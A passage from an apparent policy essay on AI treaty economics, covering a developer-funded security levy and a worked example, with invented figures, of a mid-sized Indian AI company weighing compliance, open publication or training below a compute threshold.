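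An AI fund could offer training and expert visits, as the IAEA does, but raise its money through a levy on developers instead of relying on donations. If the developers covered by the treaty earned $100 billion a year between them, a 0.1% levy would raise $100 million a year, several times what the Nuclear Security Fund has typically received. That would pay for inspectors, legal advice and security reviews in dozens of countries, but it would not cover the cost of one SL5 data centre.

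Some of the money should go to states that hold no weights. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) models what happens as a dangerous capability gets cheaper to reproduce: more groups find it worth acquiring, and the cost of stopping them may eventually exceed what governments can sustain. Sytsma concludes that controls on AI give governments limited time, which they should use to build defences and control the other things an attacker needs. For a poor country, that could mean repairing hospital software and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

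### A mid-sized developer's choice

Suppose a company in India plans to train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and a treaty requires strong security for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The company has three options. It can comply, it can publish the weights and earn money from support and hosting, or it can train a smaller model just below the threshold. The amounts below are invented and are in millions of dollars over the model's commercial life.

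| Choice | Income after running costs | Training | Security and audits | Lost through delay | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply alone | 180 | 100 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Publish the weights | 140 | 100 | 15 | 0 | 25 |
| Stay below the threshold | 110 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Comply at a shared site | 180 | 100 | 20 | 10 | 50 |

A company that publishes its model still has to pay to guard it until the release. If no shared site exists, the company makes the most money by staying below the threshold. That may be a good result if the smaller model is also less dangerous, but better training methods could make it as capable as the larger one would have been.

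If publishing brought in just $6 million more, the company would release the larger model to everyone. Requiring evidence of safety before publication would prevent it from doing so if the model were dangerous. The company would then probably stay below the threshold, and India might blame the treaty for its lack of a frontier developer.

A subsidy of just over $20 million would make complying alone the most profitable choice. A shared site would make complying the most profitable choice without a subsidy if it could both train and run models, but RAND's design can only run them. The fund in the earlier example could support four or five such companies a year if it spent money on nothing else. It would have to choose them by how dangerous their models were, or companies would have a reason to train just above the threshold to collect the money.
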